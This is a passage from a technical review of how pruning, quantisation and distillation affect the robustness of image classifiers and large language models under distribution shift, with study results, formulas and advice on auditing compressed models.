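| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

To find the affected classes, the researchers subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class, so a uniform fall would not count. They then compared these differences between the 30 compressed networks and the 30 originals, using a 5% significance threshold. That threshold would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes even if compression had no effect, so the counts for 16-bit weights and 30% sparsity are barely above chance, while the count of 637 at 90% sparsity is far above it.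 Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. As with the satellite images from Africa, users whose images mostly belong to the classes that lost relative to the average would see a worse change in accuracy than the overall figure shows.

The last column counts pruning-identified exemplars. An image is an exemplar if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones, regardless of which answer is correct. At 90% sparsity, about 10% of the test images were exemplars. But 16-bit rounding also produced 2,019 exemplars while changing accuracy by only 0.03 points. Many exemplars are therefore probably images on which the networks were almost evenly split, so a slight change to the networks changed the most common answer.

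The exemplars were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% of the other images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. The participants judged the official label wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of exemplars and 9% of other images. They found several objects in 59% of exemplars and 40% of other images, and thought 44% of exemplars and 9% of other images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab.

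Hooker and colleagues infer that much of a network's extra capacity serves unusual images. The exemplars give mixed support for this. A pruned network that switches its answer from "canoe" to "paddle" on a picture showing both has lost nothing useful, and one that stops reproducing a wrong label may have improved. The researchers themselves suggest that cleaning the data might handle some of these images better than adding weights.

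### Losses on corrupted images

The same study tested the pruned networks on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted photographs. The averages below cover the 12 corruptions for which the study gives full results.

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Three kinds of random noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 29.7% |
| Nine other corruptions | 52.9% | 50.8% | 47.8% |

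At 90% sparsity, pruning lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% on clean images, by 14 points on noisy images and by 5 points on images with other corruptions. The generalisation gap therefore grew by about 10 points for noise but by only about one for the other corruptions. An unpruned network with 72.6% accuracy on clean images would also do worse on corrupted images than one with 76.7%, but the study did not include such a network for comparison. The lower clean accuracy might account for all of the five-point loss, but the loss on noisy images seems too large to explain in this way.

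Hooker and colleagues mostly report losses as a share of the unpruned network's accuracy, which gives larger numbers. For impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a loss of 17 points or 40% in relative terms. (The paper's main text gives the 40% figure for shot noise, but its detailed results give it for impulse noise.)

The difference is greatest for ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen to be very hard for classifiers. Pruning 90% of the weights cut accuracy from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative drop of 60%, but this was a fall from only about 67 correct images to 27. A more informative measure is how often the right answer was among the network's top five guesses, which fell from 7.6% of images to 4.5%.

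### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, turned the comparison round. They fixed the acceptable loss of accuracy and measured how many weights a network could lose before exceeding it. For a network with weights $\theta$ and data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, they define the prune potential as

$$P(\theta,\mathcal{D}) = \max_{c}\left(1-\frac{\lVert c\rVert_0}{\lVert\theta\rVert_0}\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\big(y,f_{c\odot\hat\theta}(x)\big)-\ell\big(y,f_{\theta}(x)\big)\right]\le\delta.$$

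Here $c$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight that is kept and a 0 for each weight that is removed, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries, so the expression in the large round brackets is the sparsity. The retrained weights are $\hat\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The constraint allows pruning to add at most $\delta$ to the error rate, and the researchers set $\delta$ to half a percentage point. In practice, they pruned each network in repeated rounds and took the highest sparsity that met this limit.

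They tested most of their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C. They tested ResNet18 and ResNet101 on ImageNet instead. The results below are for magnitude pruning of individual weights.

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images, average | Worst corruption | Average after augmentation | Worst after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
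| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% | 84.7% | 72.6% |
| ResNet56 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% | – | – |
| ResNet101 | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% | – | – |

VGG16 could lose 98% of its weights on clean images without exceeding the limit, but for at least one corruption it couldn't lose any. The exception is WRN16-8, a network with unusually wide layers, which kept nearly all of its prune potential. The two networks look equally redundant on clean images, so a clean-image test can't show whether a network's spare capacity will remain spare under shift.

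A prune potential of zero means that even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point, but the loss could be one point or 20. To gauge the size of the loss, Liebenwein and colleagues measured how much pruning widened the gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted images. On ResNet20, the gap grew by as much as two to three points. The increase tended to rise with sparsity in most networks, but this trend was weak in WRN16-8 and ResNet101.

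The pruned networks used much the same cues as the network they came from. The researchers blanked out all but the 10% of pixels in each image that mattered most to an unpruned ResNet20. Versions pruned from that network still classified these images confidently, but a separately trained ResNet20 did not. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them would therefore probably still do so after pruning.

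### What data augmentation restores

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Liebenwein and colleagues used random corruptions as augmentation during both training and retraining, then tested the networks on other corruptions (last two columns of the table). ResNet20's average prune potential on corrupted images rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, about the same as its original figure for clean images. Its worst case rose from zero to 72.6%. The link between sparsity and a wider gap nearly disappeared in most of the networks.

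The researchers' explanation is that extra weights help training find solutions that generalise well, and that augmentation can have the same effect. But developers have to know which changes to prepare for. The held-out corruptions came from the same four families as those used in training: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For example, a network trained on shot noise and impulse noise was tested on Gaussian noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses from shifts that resemble nothing in training, and they advise against any pruning where such shifts may occur.

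Augmentation also worked less well for filter pruning. With one filter method, VGG16's average prune potential under corruption was 66.3% without augmentation and 41.5% with it, although the two figures cover different sets of corruptions. Its prune potential under the training conditions also fell, from 85.4% to 48.0%. The harder training task may have required more of the filters.

### Pruned networks that beat dense ones

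*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) argued that the earlier losses came from unsuitable pruning methods. It compared one-shot and gradual pruning with four lottery-ticket methods on CIFAR-10. The results below are for ResNet-18 at about 90% sparsity. Dense means unpruned, and OOD accuracy is the average over all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The last column gives OOD accuracy after training with AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each image and leaves out the corruptions used in the test.

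| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | OOD accuracy with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% | 21.4 | 89.2% |
| One-shot pruning | 94.1% | 71.5% | 22.6 | 87.2% |
| Gradual pruning | 94.0% | 72.9% | 21.1 | 87.7% |
| Weight rewinding | 95.2% | 74.3% | 20.9 | 89.7% |
| Learning rate rewinding | 95.6% | 76.1% | 19.5 | 89.8% |
| Edge-popup | 94.1% | 76.0% | 18.1 | 87.9% |
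| Biprop | 94.1% | 75.1% | 19.0 | 87.8% |

Without AugMix, all four lottery-ticket methods had higher OOD accuracy than the dense network. Edge-popup had lower ID accuracy than the dense network, so its effective robustness was also higher under any baseline where OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. Gradual pruning reduced OOD accuracy slightly less than ID accuracy. Of the six methods, only one-shot pruning widened the gap between ID and OOD accuracy.

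The advantage of the rewinding methods may come partly from extra training. By the researchers' formula, ten rounds of learning rate rewinding involve about 1,640 passes through the training data, compared with 160 for the dense network. In a separate test at 95% sparsity, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time. One-shot pruning with long retraining gave 70.9% OOD accuracy. Restarting the learning rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds, each of which added training, raised it to at least 75%. To tell how much of the gain comes from removing weights, the researchers would need a dense network trained for equally long with the same restarts. The extra training is less of a concern for edge-popup and biprop, which used 250 passes.

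Diffenderfer and colleagues then used the space saved by pruning to combine several pruned networks in an ensemble. They trained half of the networks with AugMix and half with added Gaussian noise, which help under different conditions. A dense ResNet-18 trained with noise scored 91.3% under Gaussian noise but 70.6% under changed contrast, while one trained with AugMix scored 81.7% and 91.0%. One version of the ensemble averages the predictions of all the networks. Another compares the fine detail in a batch of 100 test images with that of each augmented training set, and uses only the networks trained on the closer match.

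Six wide ResNet-18 networks at 95% sparsity, combined in the second way, reached 96.8% ID and 92.75% OOD. A single dense network of the same type, trained with AugMix, reached 95.6% and 89.3%. The ensemble needed about 54 megabytes, compared with 179 for the dense network, although achieving that saving would require specialised hardware. Much of the gain came from combining networks, since one pruned network alone reached 90.8% OOD. Six dense networks might have gained similarly but used far more memory. The batch method also assumes that neighbouring images share the same kind of corruption.

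### Which corruptions pruning affects

The *Supplementary Material* to *A Winning Hand* gives results for each of the 15 corruptions, and edge-popup's average advantage at 90% sparsity comes almost entirely from noise. It scored 60.7% under Gaussian noise, compared with 46.5% for the dense network, and gained 10 points under shot noise and 8.5 under impulse noise. Its gains and losses on the other 12 corruptions roughly cancelled out. Learning rate rewinding gained only about one point for each kind of noise but more for blur, including six points for images blurred as if by frosted glass. In the study by Hooker and colleagues, gradual pruning had done the most harm under noise.

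In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) sorted corruptions by spatial frequency to look for a pattern. Low-frequency corruptions, such as a change in brightness, vary slowly across an image. High-frequency ones, such as noise, vary from one pixel to the next, and blur is in between. They pruned three types of network to five levels of sparsity and plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy.

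ID accuracy often predicted OOD accuracy well for low-frequency corruptions across pruning methods. This relationship did not hold for several medium- and high-frequency corruptions. Edge-popup and biprop improved performance under high-frequency corruption, but among the networks they produced, those with higher ID accuracy could do worse on noisy images. CIFAR-10.1, a new set of ordinary photographs, differs from CIFAR-10 mainly at low frequencies, so resistance to noise is weak evidence that a pruned network would do better on new photographs.

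Frequency describes where pruning helps but doesn't explain why. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested several possible explanations, including how sharply a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. No measure, including ID accuracy, consistently predicted OOD accuracy across networks and shifts.

### Pruning, distillation and quantisation across domains

In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) tested compressed networks on a change of domain rather than on added noise or blur. They used Office-31, a set of 4,110 pictures of office objects from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained ResNets on pictures from one source and tested them on the other two, then compared filter pruning, distillation and 8-bit quantisation.

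An ordinary ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters averaged 68.8% on the unfamiliar sources. Pruning it to 4.5 million parameters lowered this to 66.2%. Larger networks pruned to the same size did much worse. ResNet-34 averaged 29.9%, and ResNet-152, which needed a far larger share of its filters removed, averaged 20.1%. Distilled students with 11.2 million parameters generally did better than the ordinary ResNet-18. Quantisation cut each network to a quarter of its size, and the researchers judged it the most robust of the three methods.

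The comparison may be unfair to pruning. The students started from ImageNet-trained weights, while Shen and colleagues describe retraining the pruned networks "from scratch" on the small Office-31 dataset. If this means that the pruned networks lost their ImageNet training, their low scores partly reflect less training data. Heavier pruning also reduced accuracy on the source data, so a low OOD score alone doesn't show that the gap between source and OOD accuracy grew.

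### Why the results conflict

The pruning method explains part of the disagreement, but less than the division into traditional and lottery-ticket methods suggests. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning, which is almost the same as learning rate rewinding, one of the best methods in *A Winning Hand*. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the starting network also has to be large enough, which fits the poor results for ResNet20 and the good ones for WRN16-8. This explanation fits VGG16 less well, because that network had ample spare capacity on clean images but still lost much of its prune potential under corruption.

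Whether a pruned network counts as robust also depends on the scoring rule. At 89% sparsity, a ResNet-18 pruned with weight rewinding was slightly more accurate than the dense network on average over the corruptions, so Diffenderfer and colleagues could count it as a success. But it was 1.0 point worse under Gaussian noise and 0.8 points worse under impulse noise, so it would fail both tests under Liebenwein and colleagues' half-point limit.

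The effect of sparsity on OOD accuracy depends on the pruning method. One-shot pruning of ResNet-18 reduced OOD accuracy by 0.1 points at 80% sparsity, 2.2 at 90% and 5.7 at 95%, while ID accuracy fell by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 points. With learning rate rewinding, OOD accuracy stayed about two points above the dense network's at all three levels. A study that tested sparsities only up to 80% would have found little difference between one-shot pruning and no pruning.

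Augmentation had a much larger effect than any of these choices. AugMix raised the dense ResNet-18's OOD accuracy by 15.5 points, whereas pruning at about 90% sparsity raised or lowered it by at most 2.4 points. AugMix also moved edge-popup from 2.3 points ahead of the dense network to 1.3 points behind it. Augmentation already provided most of the noise resistance that edge-popup offered.

Finally, how good a pruned network looks depends on what it replaces. A wide ResNet-18 pruned to about 2.2 million weights with learning rate rewinding, and trained with AugMix, scored 96.5% ID and 90.8% OOD. An ordinary dense ResNet-18 has five times as many weights and scored 95.5% and 89.2%, so the pruned network would have been the better choice for a developer with limited memory. But when Shen and colleagues pruned filters, starting from a larger network made the result worse. Pruning a large network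 can therefore produce a more robust small model, but only with a method that preserves the larger network's advantage.

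## Pruning and quantisation in language models

The best pruned image classifiers needed many rounds of retraining, which few developers can afford for a language model with billions of weights. Developers usually compress such a model once, after training, and use calibration data to limit the damage. The calibration text is typically a small sample of ordinary web pages, so the compressed model's behaviour on other kinds of text may depend on what that sample contains.

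### How Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights

Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, does poorly on language models. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues used it to remove half of LLaMA-7B's weights, and the model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9%. They point out that in large language models, a few of the numbers passing between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these numbers can affect the output more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary one.

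Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$. The norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over every token (word or word fragment) in the calibration text. Suppose an output has a weight of 0.2 on an input with a norm of 50, and a weight of 0.8 on an input with a norm of 2. Their scores are 10 and 1.6, so Wanda removes the 0.8 weight, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 weight.

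Wanda ranks the weights that feed each output separately, so every output loses the same share. It prunes the model layer by layer and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. LLaMA-7B had an average accuracy of 54.2% at 50% sparsity. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had an accuracy of 67.0% with half its weights removed and 67.1% with none removed.

SparseGPT also takes account of how inputs relate to each other. Its score is

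$$S_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If $\lambda$ is zero and the inputs are unrelated, this is Wanda's score squared. But suppose two inputs have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.9 across the calibration text. The score of a weight on either input is then only $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, of what it would otherwise be, because the other input can stand in for it. After removing a weight, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the loss. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed 50–60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy.

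This adjustment relies on the two inputs being correlated, and the strength of that correlation is estimated from the calibration text. If the inputs were no longer correlated on unfamiliar text, the adjusted weight would no longer give the right output.

### How GPTQ and AWQ round weights

At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 evenly spaced values, and weights in the same group share the same spacing. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, where a column holds all the weights applied to one input. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error that rounding caused in the layer's output on the calibration text.

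AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) protects the weights whose inputs are largest in the calibration text. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but makes the rounding finer. If the rounding step is 0.1, a weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.04. If the weight is first doubled to 0.28, it rounds to 0.3, which is equivalent to 0.15 with the input halved, so the error falls to 0.01. On average, doubling a weight halves its rounding error if the step stays the same.

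All four methods favour whatever is common in the calibration text. Suppose the sample has 65,536 tokens. One input has a value of 1 on every token, which gives a norm of 256. Another has a value of 20 on 16 tokens, perhaps the only ones in a particular language, and zero elsewhere, which gives a norm of 80. If the weights on these two inputs are equal, Wanda would remove the second weight before the first, although the second contributes 20 times as much on those 16 tokens. For a user who writes only in that language, performance would drop far more than a test on web text would show.

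### Knowledge and reasoning after compression

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The methods were Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant (8-bit quantisation), and two that combine pruning with distillation. One, Minitron, removes about half of the model, either whole layers (depth) or part of every layer (width), then trains what is left to imitate the original. The other, Low-Rank Clone, turned Qwen into a student model with 43% fewer parameters.

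The scores below give the accuracy of compressed LLaMA-3.1-8B as a percentage of the original model's, averaged over several benchmarks. The knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of facts and common sense. The reasoning benchmarks are GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

| Method | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
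|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 83.66% | 40.15% |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 85.54% | 47.50% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.92% | 81.20% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.78% | 87.41% |
| Minitron, depth | 92.25% | 46.96% |
| Minitron, width | 95.12% | 61.35% |

Von Rad and colleagues call this pattern a knowledge bias. It was weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept 90% of its knowledge score and 79% of its reasoning score under Wanda. Larger models mostly lost less, although Gupta and colleagues found that larger models repair less of the damage. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) kept 12% of its original accuracy under Wanda, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept 88%.

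A small uncompressed model outperformed a larger pruned one on GSM8K. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 72.6%, while the 8B model scored 19.5% after Wanda removed half its weights and 36.9% after SparseGPT did. A developer with limited memory would therefore do much better with the 3B model. However, Meta made the 3B model partly by pruning and distilling the 8B model, with a great deal of further training, so it isn't an ordinary small model.

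### Scores on unfamiliar data

Von Rad and colleagues also report a composite OOD score from three datasets. ToolE has 241 requests that call for an outside tool, such as a live search, and tests whether the model recognises that it can't meet them. Flipkart has 400 product reviews, and DDXPlus has 100 synthetic medical cases to diagnose. The published figures imply that ToolE makes up half of the composite and the other two a quarter each. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

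| Model | OOD composite | ToolE | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.99 | 68.48 | 92.18 | 79.51 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 59.05 | 48.13 | 93.76 | 46.15 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 68.53 | 50.62 | 93.33 | 79.52 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 74.42 | 65.56 | 92.33 | 74.21 |
| Minitron, depth | 55.08 | 24.90 | 91.01 | 79.52 |
| Minitron, width | 50.38 | 18.67 | 89.96 | 74.21 |

ToolE accounts for all of SparseGPT's loss and nearly all of Minitron's. Under Wanda, it accounts for about ten of the 18 points lost, and DDXPlus for another eight. Scores on Flipkart barely change under any method, and the pruned models score slightly higher on it than the original.

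A lower ToolE score means that the model less often recognised a request it couldn't meet, which is a different fault from getting more answers wrong on unfamiliar data. The two Minitron models also lost more than half of their ability to follow instructions, which may explain much of their fall on ToolE. SmoothQuant's ToolE score fell to 47.72, about as low as Wanda's. Its published composite score is 71.91, but the weighting that reproduces the other compressed models' composite scores would give about 66.

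On Qwen-2.5-7B, the composite score fell from 68.98 to 65.54 after pruning with Wanda but rose to 71.49 after distillation with Low-Rank Clone. The losses on LLaMA therefore do not generalise to every model and compression method.

These scores don't establish that compression does more harm OOD than ID. None of the three datasets has a matching ID test, and the answer depends on which benchmark is used instead. Minitron's depth version kept 72% of the OOD composite score, compared with 92% for knowledge and 47% for reasoning. The datasets also may not be OOD, since Flipkart and DDXPlus were public before LLaMA-3.1 came out and its training data may have included them.

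The study has one test closer to input corruption, a set of 1,200 slightly altered instructions. On this test, every compressed version of LLaMA scored within 0.7 points of the original.

### Calibrating on reasoning problems

If the calibration text determines which abilities survive pruning, choosing text that suits a user's tasks should reduce the loss on those tasks. Von Rad and colleagues replaced the web text with equal numbers of training problems from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this raised LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.9% to 55.0%. The unpruned model scored 76.8%, so the new text recovered a little under half of the loss. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.2% to 59.0%, compared with 75.6% for the unpruned model.

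Part of this gain is expected, because the calibration problems came from the same sources as the test problems. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that the calibration set did not include, LLaMA gained 8.6 points and Qwen lost half a point. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both lost accuracy.

Quantised models did not consistently improve at reasoning and sometimes became much worse at other tasks. With AWQ, calibrating Qwen on reasoning data cut its HellaSwag score from 79.6% to 54.7%.

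As with data augmentation for image classifiers, the developer has to know which conditions to prepare for, and a narrow calibration sample can do harm.

### Why small margins fail first

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) examines which abilities a damaged model loses first. Wang and Bagci damaged eight instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, all calibrated on web text. They tested the models on 16 tasks, from adding numbers to naming capital cities, and registered their predictions and pass marks before collecting the data for each test.

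For each task, they measured how far accuracy stood above chance, as a share of the original model's accuracy above chance. They then fitted this share, $c$, with a simple formula:

$$c \approx e^{-n h},$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is the task's fragility. If one task is twice as fragile as another, it keeps 64% of its score at the point where the other keeps 80%.

Tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage. Across the 16 tasks, fragility under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with fragility under random damage to the same model, well above the registered pass mark of 0.7. Without the four most extreme tasks, the correlation was still 0.727. Wanda and SparseGPT choose carefully which weights to remove, which lets them remove more before a model fails, but this hardly changed which short-answer tasks failed first.

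The best explanation that Wang and Bagci found for the order is the answer margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. If a model gives these answers probabilities of 60% and 20%, the margin is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Suppose damage shifts the margin by a random amount $\sigma\xi$, where $\sigma$ grows with the damage. An answer with margin $m$ stays correct as long as

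$$m + \sigma\xi > 0.$$

If $\xi$ follows a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is 2, an answer with a margin of 4 stays the same about 98% of the time, compared with only 69% for an answer with a margin of 1.

Survival depends here only on the ratio of margin to damage. For that to agree with the exponential formula at every strength of damage, fragility must be a power of the task's typical margin $\mu$:

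$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}.$$

Across the eight models, the median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95. With $\beta = 2$, a task with half the margin of another is four times as fragile, so it keeps 66% of its score when the other keeps 90%. Margins explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks, and in six of seven models they predicted fragility better than the original model's accuracy did. Two abilities with the same benchmark score can therefore differ widely in how much compression degrades them.

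This suggests how compression could widen the generalisation gap. If a model has smaller margins on unfamiliar data, the same damage from compression will reverse more of its answers there. Wang and Bagci did not use a shifted test set, so this is untested. By the same reasoning, a confident mistake based on a spurious feature would probably survive compression.

### Where the predictions failed

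Tasks failed in nearly the same order across models under Wanda and SparseGPT pruning, with median correlations above 0.92. Under GPTQ quantisation, the median correlation was 0.095, far below the pass mark of 0.6, although it comes from only six pairs of models. A developer can't assume that GPTQ will damage the same tasks first in different models.

The pattern also did not hold for tasks with long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on step-by-step mathematics, programming, instruction following and function calling (producing a correctly formed request to another program). Only ten of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept roughly the same position under random noise and under Wanda, below the required 75%. In three of the four models, GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise.

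The exceptions help reconcile this study with the gains from reasoning calibration. Weight selection made little difference to the order for short answers but changed it for multi-step mathematics, where von Rad and colleagues found that the choice of calibration text mattered.

For short answers, Wang and Bagci could also estimate how much accuracy a compressed model would keep. They based each estimate on the task's fragility under random damage and the strength of the compression, measured on four other tasks. Their median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, narrowly missing their target of 10. Assuming that every task declined equally gave a median error of 20 to 21 points.

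### Whether knowledge really survives best

The benchmarks behind the supposed knowledge bias differ in format as well as content. Most knowledge questions are multiple choice, while GSM8K and MATH-500 require the model to write out a solution. Wang and Bagci asked the same questions in four formats to separate the effects of format and content. Under compression, writing a bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing from a list. The figure was 2.1 times for writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and 6.5 times for writing it twice with a comma between. Many of these failures were formatting errors. In the function-calling test, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those contained the right function and values.

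Guessing also inflates the knowledge scores. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score 25%. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 61.4% before compression and 40.6% after Wanda, so it kept 66% of its accuracy but only 43% of its accuracy above chance. The same correction can be applied to the other methods in von Rad and colleagues' results:

| Method | MMLU kept | MMLU kept above chance | GSM8K kept |
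|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Minitron, depth | 99% | 99% | 39% |
| Minitron, width | 94% | 91% | 67% |

For the two pruning methods, the correction at least halves the gap between knowledge and reasoning but doesn't eliminate it. For Minitron's depth version, the gap hardly changes. The remaining gap could come from the content of the questions or from the need to write a long answer, and these scores can't separate the two.

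Other evidence suggests that multi-step reasoning is fragile in its own right. Wang and Bagci found that each extra number in an addition made the task more fragile, with the format unchanged. They also re-examined 13 published rankings of which abilities fail first. In nine, the gap between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared abilities within one format. One ranking that held came from a study of layer removal, in which accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.0% to 10.6%, while accuracy on MMLU held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning.

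Compression therefore seems to damage long reasoning more than the ability to pick a familiar fact from a list. Knowledge in general is less robust than recall of familiar facts. In Wang and Bagci's tests, models retained the capital cities of well-known countries longest, while their performance on MMLU's knowledge questions was more fragile than on the average task.

### Rare facts and distribution shift

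Which facts a model loses depends partly on how common the answer is. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appeared in a large public collection of training text, using only questions that the undamaged model got right. Rarer answers failed sooner. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, but the correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model just had to copy from the prompt. The result for rare answers is similar to what Hooker and colleagues found for unusual images.

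Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They applied 11 compression methods to three models and grouped questions by how well known their subjects were. The models remained most accurate on well-known subjects under mild compression, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones.

One of Wang and Bagci's two explanations is that the obscure groups include lucky answers, because Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the model knew. This seems insufficient, since Wu and colleagues also report losses among previously correct answers. When they removed 5% of a model's layers, it lost 19% of its previously correct answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about other subjects, although a second dataset gave a less consistent pattern.

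The other explanation, that facts with common answers survive compression better, is more convincing. A question about which sport an obscure footballer plays has a rare subject but a very common answer. In Wang and Bagci's data on capitals, the answer's frequency predicted whether a fact survived when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency predicted almost nothing when they held the answer's frequency constant. They did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

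Losing rare facts makes a model less robust to distribution shift when the shift makes questions about those facts more common. The loss alone does not amount to reduced robustness, because rare questions can come from the same source as common ones. Suppose compression lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% on common questions and from 60% to 40% on rare ones. If 5% of questions are rare, average accuracy falls by 2.9 points, from 88.5% to 85.6%. If half are rare, it falls by 11 points, from 75% to 64%, and the generalisation gap grows by about eight points.

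This reasoning doesn't apply to other kinds of shift. For example, a misspelt question about Paris still has a common answer, and a new hospital's records may use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Only tests on matched ID and OOD data can show whether compression makes a model worse at handling these shifts.

### What an audit should check

Published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original rarely include the evidence needed to check them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with published individual answers for the tasks in question. Five came with too little information to assess.

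Average accuracy can hide large changes because gains and losses cancel. Singh compared answers across 1,707 model-task pairs and found that the share of questions that changed between right and wrong after compression was typically about five times the change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of these the model got different questions right after compression. New errors can also be hard to spot. Wu and colleagues found that after mild or moderate compression, models gave newly wrong answers with a typical confidence of 0.4 to 0.6.

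An audit should therefore set a margin $m$ in advance and test enough questions to establish equivalence within it. If the true difference is zero and a share $p_d$ of answers changes between right and wrong, Singh's formula for the number needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence, with a 5% error rate. At the 14% disagreement typical for MMLU, a two-point margin requires about 2,160 questions, and a one-point margin requires about 8,640.

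Measuring robustness to distribution shift takes more data than measuring a single accuracy loss, because it means estimating the difference between two losses. With 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution questions, and 12% of answers changing on each set, the 95% margin of error for the change in the generalisation gap is about ±3 percentage points. DDXPlus has only 100 cases, so it could reveal only very large effects.

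The shifted tests should cover the conditions users will create, including rare answers, other languages and altered prompts, and not share sources with the calibration data. Auditors should also repeat the compression with different calibration samples. When Singh drew new samples from the same collection of text, the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ reversed in five of eight comparisons.

Scoring needs the same care, because changing the rule for extracting final answers raised one uncompressed model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. An audit should record format failures separately from wrong answers and compare abilities using a single format.

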